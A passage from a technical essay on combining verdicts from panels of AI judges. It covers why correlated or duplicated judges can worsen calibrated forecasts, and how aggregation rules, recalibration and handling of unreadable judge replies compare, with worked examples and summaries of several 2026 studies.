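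The one-coin rule uses the correct accuracy for every judge but counts the copies' single observation five times. Each copy gets a weight of 0.405, for a total of 2.027. This exceeds the 0.8 judge's 1.386, so the rule's answer matches the copies' whenever they disagree with that judge. The copies are right in only 27% of those cases. Accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the Brier score rises from 0.160 to 0.227, and log loss rises to 0.683, barely better than the 0.693 for always answering 0.5.

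### Overreacting to information

Counting the same evidence several times is a form of overreaction. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of how overreaction can make information harmful. An action gains 20 units in one state and loses 30 in the other, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the first state is above 0.6. A signal raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.5625, which is still too low. Someone who overreacts and believes it is 0.625 will act and lose 1.875 units on average, whereas without the signal they would not have acted and would have lost nothing.

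Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort correct probabilities in a fixed way, Bayes' law is the only one under which more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision. The theorem does not strictly cover the one-coin rule, because that rule's distortion depends on the panel. The one-coin rule leaves a correct probability of 0.727 unchanged with one copy of the weak judge but changes it to 0.345 with five.

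More cautious forecasts are only a partial remedy. People who underreact, moving only part of the way from their prior to the correct probability, never do worse with a signal than with none. But they can do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one. Suppose someone facing the same choice always moves halfway. With a signal that leads to correct probabilities of 0 or 0.75, they earn 5 units on average. With a more informative signal that leads to correct probabilities of 0, 0.625 or 0.875, they earn only 4.58, because they fail to act when the correct probability is 0.625.

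### How far recalibration helps

Temperature scaling moves the one-coin forecasts closer to 50%. With five copies, the best temperature is about 2.3, and it lowers log loss from 0.683 to 0.570. Platt scaling and beta calibration do no better, because good and bad items are symmetric here and the extra parameters have nothing to correct. Under all three methods, the forecast still favors the copies' verdict when the judges disagree.

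Isotonic regression can fit any map that never decreases, but the correct map here decreases between two scores. When only the 0.8 judge passes an item, the score is −0.64 and the true probability is 0.727. When only the copies pass it, the score is 0.64 and the true probability is 0.273. The best map that never decreases therefore forecasts 0.5 for both scores. Its log loss is 0.56 × 0.410 + 0.44 × 0.693 = 0.535, still worse than that of the 0.8 judge alone.

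The table shows how the log loss changes with the number of copies. Each recalibration map is the best of its kind.

| Copies of the 0.6 judge | One-coin rule alone | With temperature, Platt or beta calibration | With the best non-decreasing map | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
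| 3 | 0.538 | 0.523 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.535 | 0.487 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.570 | 0.535 | 0.487 |
| 10 | 1.321 | 0.622 | 0.535 | 0.487 |

With up to three copies, the 0.8 judge outweighs the copies combined, so the scores are in the right order and a non-decreasing map can undo the overcounting completely. A fourth copy reverses the order of the two middle scores. As the number of copies grows, the loss for the three smoother maps approaches 0.673, the loss of the weak judge alone.

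On JudgeBench, Li's full panel also did worse after temperature scaling than the top three judges did without it. Repeated evidence could explain that result, but the published tables can't confirm it.

### A published example with partial dependence

Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but partial dependence is harder to notice and can cause the same failure. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges who vote 0 or 1. Judges 1 and 3 tend to agree whatever the label, and judge 2 tends to differ from them. When judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1, the true probability that the label is 1 is 0.038. A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives 0.968.

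That pattern occurs on only about 0.25% of items, so it is a poor guide to the average loss. But the paper lists the probability of every pattern, which is enough to calculate the log loss for the whole example.

| Forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Judge 3 alone | 0.361 |
| All three judges, correct probabilities | 0.357 |
| All three judges, assuming independence | 0.504 |
| The same, after the best non-decreasing recalibration | 0.367 |

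The ranking is the same as with five copies. Adding two judges helps slightly if the evaluator uses the correct probabilities, and hurts under the independence rule, even after recalibration. The independence rule uses two error rates for each judge, so the failure isn't due to describing each judge by a single accuracy.

A judge's error rates can be misleading on their own, as judge 2 shows. It votes 1 on 38% of the items labelled 1 and on 3% of those labelled 0, so the independence rule gives it a weight of +3.08. But once the other two votes are known, a vote of 1 from judge 2 is evidence *against* label 1, so its correct weight is −2.13.

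### Three repairs and their cost in labels

In the five-copies case, three methods reach the correct log loss of 0.487:

- **A joint table** needs only four probabilities here, but it would need up to 64 if the judges were not exact copies.
- **A fitted weight for each judge**, usually from logistic regression, requires six weights and a constant. The 0.8 judge gets a weight of 1.386, and the copies' weights must sum to 0.405. The labels cannot determine how to divide that sum, but a penalty on squared weights divides it equally, giving each copy 0.081.
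- **A recalibration map that need not be monotone** estimates a probability for each distinct score, so it can assign 0.727 to −0.64 and 0.273 to 0.64. It needs enough labels at every score, or the evaluator has to group nearby scores and risk mixing patterns with different probabilities.

A standard approximation is that each fitted number adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected log loss, if the formula is right and the number of labels, n, is large. The weak judge's information lowers the loss by 0.013 nats, which offsets the loss added by one extra weight at about 40 labels. Exact copies need only this one extra weight, because only their sum matters. Five near-copies need five weights, and if together they were no more informative than one copy, it would take about 200 labels to offset the added loss. According to Zhu and colleagues, the estimation error of a linear formula depends on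 the number of judges, while that of a joint table depends on the number of possible patterns.

The third repair works only if different patterns have different scores. Suppose a panel consists of the 0.8 judge and two copies of a judge that is right two times in three. The copies' combined weight is 2 × ln 2 = ln 4, the same as the 0.8 judge's weight, so the score is zero whenever they disagree with it, whichever side passed the item. A map applied to the score therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

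#### When one weight per judge is enough

The second repair does not always reach the correct forecast. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, in which the log-probability of a pattern of votes includes one term for each judge and one for each pair of judges. If the pair terms are the same under both labels, they cancel when the evaluator compares the labels, and the correct log-odds are a weighted sum of the votes, with weights that account for the dependence. If the pair terms differ between labels, whether two judges agree is also evidence about the label, and the formula needs a term for each pair.

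In the paper's extreme case, every judge votes 1 half the time under either label, so a single vote carries no information about the label and the independence rule always returns the base rate. But most judges vote the same way when the label is 1, and the votes split more evenly when it is 0. Someone who looks at how lopsided the vote is therefore makes fewer and fewer errors as the panel grows, so adding judges does not close the gap between the two methods.

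The authors also tested these models with six AI judges on three tasks.

| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | One corrected weight per judge | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 61% | 64% | 68% |

They fitted every model to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using labels, but the correction depended on the model of dependence being roughly right. The figures are accuracies, so they do not show whether the probabilities also improved.

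### The freedom to ignore a judge

The guarantee can hold even if the evaluator uses a limited family of formulas instead of the true probabilities. It holds if the family lets the evaluator ignore the new judge and the evaluator chooses the best formula in the family.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state the first condition for a single input and call it *optional ignorance*. If any formula in the family can produce a forecast, the family must also contain a formula that gives that forecast for every input. The *usable information* in an input is how much seeing it lowers the best expected log loss the family can achieve. Under optional ignorance, this amount cannot be negative.

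Usable information depends on the family, unlike ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message may contain an opponent's plans, but it is almost useless to a forecaster who can't decrypt it. Similarly, in the earlier example of a judge that is reliable only on short answers, a joint table can use the answer's length, but a formula that only adds one weight for the verdict and one for the length can't.

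For panels, the condition has to apply to each judge separately. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends it to several inputs. For any formula in the family and any verdict the new judge could give, such as "pass", the family must also contain a formula that ignores the new judge and makes the same forecasts from the old verdicts as the first formula makes when the new judge gives that verdict.

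The simplest proof of the original guarantee then works within the family. Every forecast available without the new judge is still available with it, so the lowest expected loss cannot rise.

This explains why recalibrating the one-coin score was not enough. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can discard the whole panel by assigning every score the same probability, so a well-fitted map can't do worse than having no judges. But neither can discard only the five copies, because that would require forecasts of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 as the score rises, and both maps are monotone. The panel can therefore do worse than one of its own members. An unrestricted map can assign those four probabilities, so it repairs the failure.

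Hewitt and colleagues describe a similar failure in neural networks. If the first layer is fixed at random values, it mixes the inputs before the trainable layers receive them, so the network may be unable to ignore any one input. In the same way, the one-coin rule mixes the verdicts with fixed weights before the recalibration map is fitted.

#### Stacking and regularised regression

Stacking fits a second formula to the outputs of several forecasters. One version takes a weighted average of their forecasts, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. It can give a new forecaster a weight of zero, so the condition holds.

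*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) tests this version with copies. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the eight candidate models have means of 1 to 8. The authors keep adding copies of the model with mean 4. With each copy, Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability, gives the copied model more weight, and the averaged forecasts get worse. Stacking's forecasts do not change, apart from small numerical fluctuations.

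An evaluator that is free to ignore a judge avoids harm but may not get the full benefit. In the five-copies case, the best weighted average gives the 0.8 judge a weight of about 0.93 and has a log loss of 0.499, which is only about a tenth of the possible improvement over the 0.8 judge alone. An average can't be more confident than its most confident member, so when the judges agree it can't reach the 0.857 that logistic regression on the verdicts can reach by adding evidence instead of averaging probabilities.

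Regularised regression also satisfies the condition if it limits the total size of the weights, because a weight of zero adds nothing to the total. If it instead adds a penalty to the loss, the guarantee covers only the sum of loss and penalty, so the loss itself could still rise. A penalty on squared weights also favours copies. Five weights of 0.081 add a fifth as much penalty as one weight of 0.405, so the regression shrinks the combined weight of a copied judge less than the weight of an equally informative judge that appears once. An evaluator with unlimited labels can avoid both problems by reducing the penalty to zero.

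## Nine models with about two independent votes

Few panels contain exact copies of a judge, but models from different developers may still make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in a panel of nine language models and concluded that they provide only about two independent votes' worth of information. This is a good reason to distrust a large majority vote among AI judges. It is much weaker evidence about probability forecasts, because the paper tests the accuracy of votes, not the optimal calibrated risk.

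### Measuring the overlap

Two of the judges came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three of the four tasks came from ChaosNLI, a collection of language-inference questions with 100 human answers each. In its MNLI and SNLI parts, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each part, with equal shares of low, medium and high annotator disagreement, and used the majority answer as the label. The fourth task was to pick the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

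Kohli scored each judge's answers as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. On MNLI, the average correlation over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts this correlation into a number of votes. Suppose the errors of k judges each have variance v and their average correlation is r. The average of the k errors then has variance

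(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes.

If the correlation stays the same as the panel grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here. Most of that comes from the first few judges, since Kohli's panels of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, found similar limits for 13 judges that give scores instead of votes. The average correlation was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, so the limits are about 2.0 and 1.4.

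Some of the overlap comes from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten human answers independently for each item, and even these panels had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But difficulty explains little of the overlap between the models. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

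Using models from different developers did not help much. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the overlap, leaving 1.94 effective votes.

### Majority votes and the best single judge

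Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority would be if the judges had the same error rates but erred independently. It used separate error rates for each judge, label and level of human disagreement. The table compares the simulated results with those of the actual majority vote and three other ways of combining the votes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
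| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

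On the three language-inference datasets, the panel's majority vote was 8 to 22 points less accurate than it would have been with independent voters. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, well within chance. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel would have raised its accuracy, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, coming from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 MNLI items, that answer was right only 90.9% of the time. With independent errors, a unanimous panel would almost never be wrong. The reliability of unanimous answers varies between panels, though. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) used five judges to assess how AI agents respond to risk. The judges agreed with human annotators on 76.5% of items overall and on 97.7% of those where they were unanimous.

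### How much better aggregation could recover

Kohli reports that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting. Dawid–Skene did best, gaining 0.8 of a possible 7.6 points on AlphaNLI. The 11% figure excludes weights based on error correlations because their results were unstable. Those weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

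Kohli concludes from this that no weighting scheme can get around the correlation, but the table contains a counterexample. Giving the best judge a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli notes that finding the best judge requires labels, but the accuracy-weighted vote used labels too. Choosing the best of nine judges on the same items used to measure its accuracy slightly inflates that accuracy, but this is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point lead on 1,000 items.

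Accuracy weights fail here because the judges' accuracies on MNLI range only from 64% to 72%, so the weighted vote is nearly a plain majority and the weaker judges still affect the result. Dawid–Skene and the one-coin rule both assume independent errors. Kohli did not test a method that fits one weight per judge directly to the labels, or one that estimates a probability for each pattern of verdicts.

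The benchmark of independent voting is also a poor measure of what better aggregation could achieve, because it describes a different, hypothetical panel. The number of effective votes does not measure how well the best rule could do with the verdicts these nine judges actually gave.

### A panel with few effective votes and no uncertainty

How much a judge contributes to a probability forecast depends on what its verdict reveals about the label once the other verdicts are known. The number of effective votes depends only on how often pairs of judges are wrong together. A constructed example shows how much the two can differ.

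Suppose half of the items are good. Judge A gives the wrong verdict when a hidden error occurs and the right one otherwise. The error occurs on 40% of good items and 40% of bad ones. Judge B gives "pass" when the error occurs and "fail" when it doesn't. Its verdict is independent of whether the item is good, so it is right exactly half the time.

| What the evaluator uses | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
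| Judge A | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| Judge B | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Both, with one fitted weight each | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| Both, with a joint table | 1.00 | 0 |

An evaluator using a joint table of both verdicts is always right, because it accepts A's verdict when B reports "fail" and reverses it when B reports "pass". A formula with one weight per judge cannot do this, as in the earlier example of answer length.

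The errors of A and B are uncorrelated, so the pair has two effective votes. But A paired with a judge that answers at random also has two effective votes, and that pair's log loss is no better than A's alone.

The effective-vote count can even rank a less informative panel above a more informative one. In a panel of eight copies of judge A and one of judge B, 28 of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and 8 have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.778, so the panel has only 1.25 effective votes, yet its verdicts determine every label. Nine independent judges that are each right 60% of the time have nine effective votes, but the best guess from their verdicts is right only 73% of the time.

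A real judge is unlikely to report another's errors exactly, but one that reacts to whatever misleads judge A, such as the length of an answer, could still help correct some of those errors. The example doesn't mean that every correlated panel has hidden gains. Eight copies of A without B have one effective vote and no more information than one copy. A low effective vote count can therefore occur whether or not the other judges add information.

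### What the nine votes reveal about doubt

Kohli does not report log loss, but an appendix gives the majority's accuracy for each way the nine votes on MNLI can split.

| Split of the nine votes | Items | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% |

The other items have votes for all three answers. An evaluator who estimates the probability that the majority's answer is right, knowing only that it is right 72% of the time, has a log loss of 0.593. Also knowing the accuracy for each vote split reduces the log loss to about 0.53, even after an allowance for estimating those accuracies from the same items. Accuracy stays at 72% because the answers don't change.

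By comparison, an evaluator who has only the best single judge and knows only that it is right 71.8% of the time has a log loss of 0.595. The judge's reliability may vary with its answer, so the loss from using it could be somewhat lower. This rough comparison suggests that a panel with no real advantage in accuracy can still help identify doubtful items.

The judges' shared mistakes also lean toward "contradiction". All nine were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and the wrong answer was "contradiction" on about half of those, although it is the right answer for only 16.5% of items. An evaluator with enough labels could therefore learn to trust an agreed "contradiction" less than other agreed answers.

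Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that the count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They applied 32 judges to the same three ChaosNLI datasets. A count like Kohli's gave 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. It would take 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers to match the full spread of human opinion on an item as closely as the panel does. A third count, based on how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. More variety does not always help. In one of their constructed examples, a panel scores 14% higher on the underlying measure of variety, but its average has a 25% larger squared error.

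### A panel with 2.6 effective votes that beat every member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel with about as many effective votes as Kohli's but the opposite result. Its judges checked whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as the colour of a laptop stand. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges, which assessed 12,726 synthetic products in four languages. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel had 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority vote was right on 95.2% of items, and the best single judge on 92.1%.

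Errors were more correlated between prompts for the same model (0.53) than between different models (0.34). Accordingly, three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. With three prompts per model, going from three models to all seven raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.2%.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the panel helped produce the labels. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it. The panel's majority agreed with that label for 88.9% of products, and the researchers accepted those labels without review, so the majority is right by definition on those products. An expert decided the remaining labels.

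In the researchers' own audit, an expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of all products have a wrong label that matches the panel's majority vote. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%. To match that, the best single judge would have to be right on roughly half or more of those products, where most of the panel was wrong. That is possible but not especially likely, so the panel probably did beat its members, but by less than the published three points.

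Kohli's panel had 2.35 effective votes on SNLI and scored 6.5 points below its best member, while this panel had 2.6 and beat its best member. A majority vote does badly when one judge is much better than the others or when most judges make the same errors. The number of effective votes does not show whether one judge is much better than the rest.

### When nobody knows how the errors are related

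So far, the evaluator has had labels that show how the judges err together. An evaluator may instead know each judge's error rates from separate tests and have no items that all the judges assessed. For this situation, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff, which is its expected payoff under the least favourable relation between the sources.

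With two possible states and two possible actions, the safest rule is to use the best single source and ignore the rest. In one example, the US Centers for Disease Control sets guidelines for a Covid treatment. It knows how cough and fever each relate to Covid and to flu, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. The safest guideline is to treat every patient with a cough and ignore fever. The same reasoning applies to the strict and lenient judges from earlier, when releasing a good output gains 1 unit and releasing a bad one loses 9.

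If the developer releases everything the strict judge passes, it releases 500 good outputs and 50 bad ones, for a net gain of 50 units regardless of how the judges' errors are related. Requiring a pass from both judges has a lower guaranteed gain, although it seems more cautious. In the worst case, the 50 good outputs that the lenient judge fails are all ones the strict judge passes, and the lenient judge also passes the 50 bad ones. The developer then releases 450 good outputs and 50 bad ones, for a net gain of zero. In the best case, the same rule gains 500 units.

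A probability forecast serves many decisions at once, so the safest rule generally uses several sources. The theorem for more than two actions splits a decision into a series of yes-or-no choices, each with its own confidence threshold, and uses the best single source for each. The strict judge is better at high thresholds and the lenient judge at low ones, so both contribute.

For these two judges, one safe rule is to forecast 0.909 when both pass an output, 0.091 when both fail it and 0.5 when they disagree. Its log loss is never above 0.479, compared with 0.551 for either judge alone. The loss is highest when the lenient judge passes everything the strict judge passes. If the lenient judge fails some of those outputs instead, equal numbers of "both pass" and "both fail" outcomes become disagreements, among good outputs and among bad ones. In each such pair, one forecast was right and the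 other wrong, so replacing both with 0.5 lowers their combined log loss from 2.49 nats to 1.39.

| How the two judges' verdicts relate | Log loss of the safe rule | Log loss with known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The lenient judge passes everything the strict judge passes | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Their errors are independent | 0.452 | 0.446 |
| They disagree as often as their pass rates allow | 0.424 | 0.381 |

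The safe rule never gives a more confident forecast than the more confident judge would alone. If both judges pass an output, the forecast is 0.909, the same as after a pass from the strict judge alone. Someone who knew the judges' errors were independent could raise the forecast to 0.95.

#### Why this does not contradict Blackwell

De Oliveira and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem in their proof. For any given relation between the sources, seeing all of them is at least as informative as seeing one, because dropping the others is a garbling. An extra source can therefore never lower the guaranteed payoff, but it may not raise it.

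The theorem about panels assumes that the evaluator knows the probability of the label given all the verdicts. Here the evaluator doesn't, and must choose a rule that works for every possible relation among the sources. For a yes-or-no decision, the safest rule is to use only the best source, because in the worst case the others add nothing, though they may add a great deal in the actual case.

De Oliveira and colleagues also show that, when there are two states, another source improves the guarantee only if it is the best single source for at least one of the yes-or-no choices. The 0.6 judge from the first examples is never the best, because taken alone it is a garbling of the 0.8 judge. If nobody knows how the two judges' errors are related, the best guaranteed log loss is therefore 0.500 with or without the 0.6 judge. Independent errors would allow 0.487, but to count on that, the evaluator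 needs labelled items that both judges assessed, or some other evidence of independence.

### Estimating shared causes of error without labels

Another approach is to infer from the judges' scores why they make the same mistakes. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each score as the result of the answer's true quality and of hidden *confounders*, other causes that affect several judges at once. For example, the judges might all prefer longer answers. Fitting this model does not require labels.

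CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores. An entry of zero in this matrix means, for normally distributed scores, that two judges are unrelated once all the other scores are known. Direct links between a few judges produce a few non-zero entries, while a hidden cause that affects many judges leaves a simple pattern across the whole matrix. CARE separates the matrix into these two parts and then uses one of two methods:

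- CARE-SVD, for numerical scores, finds the main directions in the second part. It treats the strongest as quality and the others as confounders.
- CARE-Tensor, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, divides the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden causes. It then uses the way scores vary across all three groups to estimate how judges behave for each combination of quality and confounder.

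The researchers tested both with 11 to 20 open-weight judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is over majority voting on UltraFeedback. The improvement over the best other method on that dataset is about 8%.

Six of the datasets had two possible answers. CARE-Tensor was more accurate than every older method on five of them and 0.4 points behind the best on the sixth. Its largest gain was on a set of summaries, where it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best older method. CARE-SVD was less reliable and did worse than a majority vote on three of the six. In the worst case, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote.

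Kohli cites but does not test an earlier version of CARE, and argues that such methods face the same limit as other ways of combining votes. The gain on summaries shows that correlated errors do not always prevent better aggregation. But that test used different, mostly smaller judges, so Kohli's panel might have gained less. The results also measure accuracy and average error, and do not show whether CARE's probabilities are calibrated.

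The method's most doubtful step is deciding which hidden cause is quality. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest hidden cause the judges share. If all the judges respond more to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality and give long answers higher scores. Shin and Sala's proof that unlabelled scores alone cannot distinguish quality from bias applies here too. Where the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items with human ratings. This set can be much smaller than one for fitting every weight, because it only has to show which of a few hidden causes matches the human ratings.

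## A judge whose verdicts are often unreadable

The examples so far assume that every judge gives a verdict on every item. In practice, a judge writes a reply and a program has to find the verdict in it. Li's LLMBar panel includes a small open-weight judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Even after Li revised the prompt, the program found a verdict in this judge's replies for only 227 of 419 items (54%).

Li asks each added judge for a short justification followed by the letter A or B in double square brackets. The program deletes any separate reasoning block and searches for the bracketed letter. If it doesn't find one, it tries up to three progressively looser searches: for a letter in bold, for a phrase such as "Assistant A" in the last 80 characters, and for a bare A or B at the end. If all four searches fail, it records the verdict as missing, and the one-coin rule leaves that judge out of the total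 for that item.

Looser matching recovers some unreadable verdicts but can also record verdicts the judge never gave. A reply that ends "I see no reason to prefer Assistant A" would probably count as a vote for A.

### Unreadable as a third verdict

The evaluator sees whether a reply is readable, and this may be related to the label. For example, a judge might exceed its length limit more often when assessing a confused answer. Blackwell's experiments can have any number of signals, so a judge that reports "pass", reports "fail" or writes something unreadable is an experiment with three signals. If the evaluator records all three and knows the probabilities, the guarantee holds however often the judge's replies are unreadable.

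Suppose half of the outputs are good, and a judge's reply is unreadable for 70% of the bad outputs and 22% of the good ones. Overall, 46% of its replies are unreadable, the same share as for Li's judge. An output is then good with probability 0.11 ÷ 0.46 = 0.239 after an unreadable reply and 0.39 ÷ 0.54 = 0.722 after a readable one. An evaluator who knows only whether each reply was readable has a log loss of

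0.46 × h(0.239) + 0.54 × h(0.722) = 0.572.

That loss is 0.121 nats below the 0.693 nats of a coin-flip forecast. A judge that is always readable and right 60% of the time lowers the loss by only 0.020 nats.

Now suppose that the readable verdicts are right 60% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike.

| Reply | Share of good outputs | Share of bad outputs | Probability that the output is good |
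|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.468 | 0.120 | 0.796 |
| Fail | 0.312 | 0.180 | 0.634 |
| Unreadable | 0.220 | 0.700 | 0.239 |

Here a "fail" *raises* the probability that the output is good from 0.5 to 0.634, because the reply being readable is stronger evidence for a good output than the word "fail" is against it.

### Other ways to treat a missing verdict

Evaluators rarely treat an unreadable reply as a third verdict. The table compares the alternatives for this judge, first alone and then together with the 0.8 judge from the earlier examples. Given the label, the 0.8 judge's errors are independent of this judge's replies.

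| Treatment of unreadable replies | Log loss, this judge alone | Log loss, with the 0.8 judge |
|---|---|---|
| This judge is not used | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Keep them as a third verdict | 0.563 | 0.416 |
| Count them as "fail" | 0.616 | 0.450 |
| Skip the judge on those items (one-coin rule) | 0.682 | 0.493 |
| Replace them with a random verdict | 0.687 | 0.497 |
| Drop those items from the calibration set | 0.794 | 0.568 |

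Counting unreadable replies as "fail" and replacing them at random are both garblings of the three-signal judge, because neither depends on the label. They lose information, but they can't do harm if the evaluator then calculates the correct probabilities for the altered verdicts, which is the assumption used in the table. Counting them as "fail" works fairly well here only because most of the unreadable replies are about bad outputs.

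Skipping the judge when its verdict is unreadable loses most of the information in this example. A missing verdict adds zero to the one-coin score, halfway between a pass and a fail, although the true probability is lower after a missing verdict than after either. A non-decreasing recalibration map cannot correct that order. For this judge alone, the best such map merges the unreadable replies with the fails and reaches 0.616, the same as counting them as "fail".

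If unreadable replies are unrelated to the label given everything else on record, skipping them loses no information, while counting them as "fail" can make the combined assessment worse. Suppose 46% of a judge's replies are unreadable, whatever the quality of the output, and the judge is right on 80% of the rest. Skipping the unreadable replies gives a log loss of 0.589, the best attainable. If the evaluator instead gives each one the full weight of a real "fail", the loss is 0.692, almost as bad as a coin flip. Re-estimating the judge's error rates with the unreadable replies counted as "fail" lowers the loss only to 0.623.

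Dropping items with unreadable replies does more damage than any other option in the table because it changes the population. Among items with a readable reply, 72.2% of the outputs are good, so an evaluator who calibrates only on those items learns the wrong base rate. When a new reply is unreadable, the evaluator falls back on that base rate, although only 24% of outputs with unreadable replies are good. Adding the weak judge then makes the panel worse than the 0.8 judge alone.

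An evaluator who also drops these items from the test set won't notice the problem. The remaining 54% of items leave out most of the bad outputs, and on them the weak judge alone has an average log loss of 0.575, which looks like a clear improvement on 0.693.

### Unreadable replies when the judge compares two answers

Li's judge compares two answers in random order. An unreadable reply gives little evidence about which answer is better, unless the judge fails more often when the better answer is in one position than in the other. The figure of 0.121 nats in the example therefore applies to judges that grade single outputs.

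In a comparison, an evaluator can still use one judge's unreadable reply to decide how much to trust the other judges. Suppose a second judge is unreadable on half of the pairs, mostly difficult ones, and its readable verdicts are uninformative. The 0.8 judge is right on 90% of the pairs where the second judge is readable and on 70% of the others. An evaluator who records which replies are unreadable has a log loss of (h(0.9) + h(0.7)) ÷ 2 = 0.468, compared with 0.500 for the 0.8 judge alone. Adding an independent, always readable 0.6 judge instead would reduce the loss by less.

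The one-coin rule can't use this information, because a missing verdict leaves the score unchanged. A joint table can use it, and so can a regression in which the weight of the 0.8 judge's verdict depends on whether the second judge's verdict was readable.

### A faulty parser and a changed parser

A program that extracts verdicts, called a *parser*, can also misread them. For example, a parser that searches a reply for "CORRECT" will also find it inside "INCORRECT", so it will read every verdict as a pass unless it checks for the longer word first.

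If the same fault is present during calibration and use, it is a garbling of the judge's replies, because the program has no access to the labels. The calibrator learns how informative the misread verdicts are. With this fault, they carry no information, so a well-fitted calibrator ignores the judge. The evaluator loses the judge's information, but the forecasts are no worse than they would be without that judge.

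If the parser changes after calibration, the old probabilities no longer apply. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the 0.8 judge with the words "PASS" and "FAIL", then changes the prompt to ask for "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" and parses the replies with the faulty search. Every output counts as a pass and gets a forecast of 0.8. If half of the outputs are bad, the log loss rises from 0.500 to 0.916.

Fixing a fault can do even more damage. If the parser swapped the 0.8 judge's verdicts during calibration and someone later fixes the parser, the log loss rises to 1.332. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the judges' full replies, running the new parser on the calibration set's replies, and refitting the probabilities. This requires no new labels.

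### How often judges are unreadable, and why

#### Replies that are too long or too short

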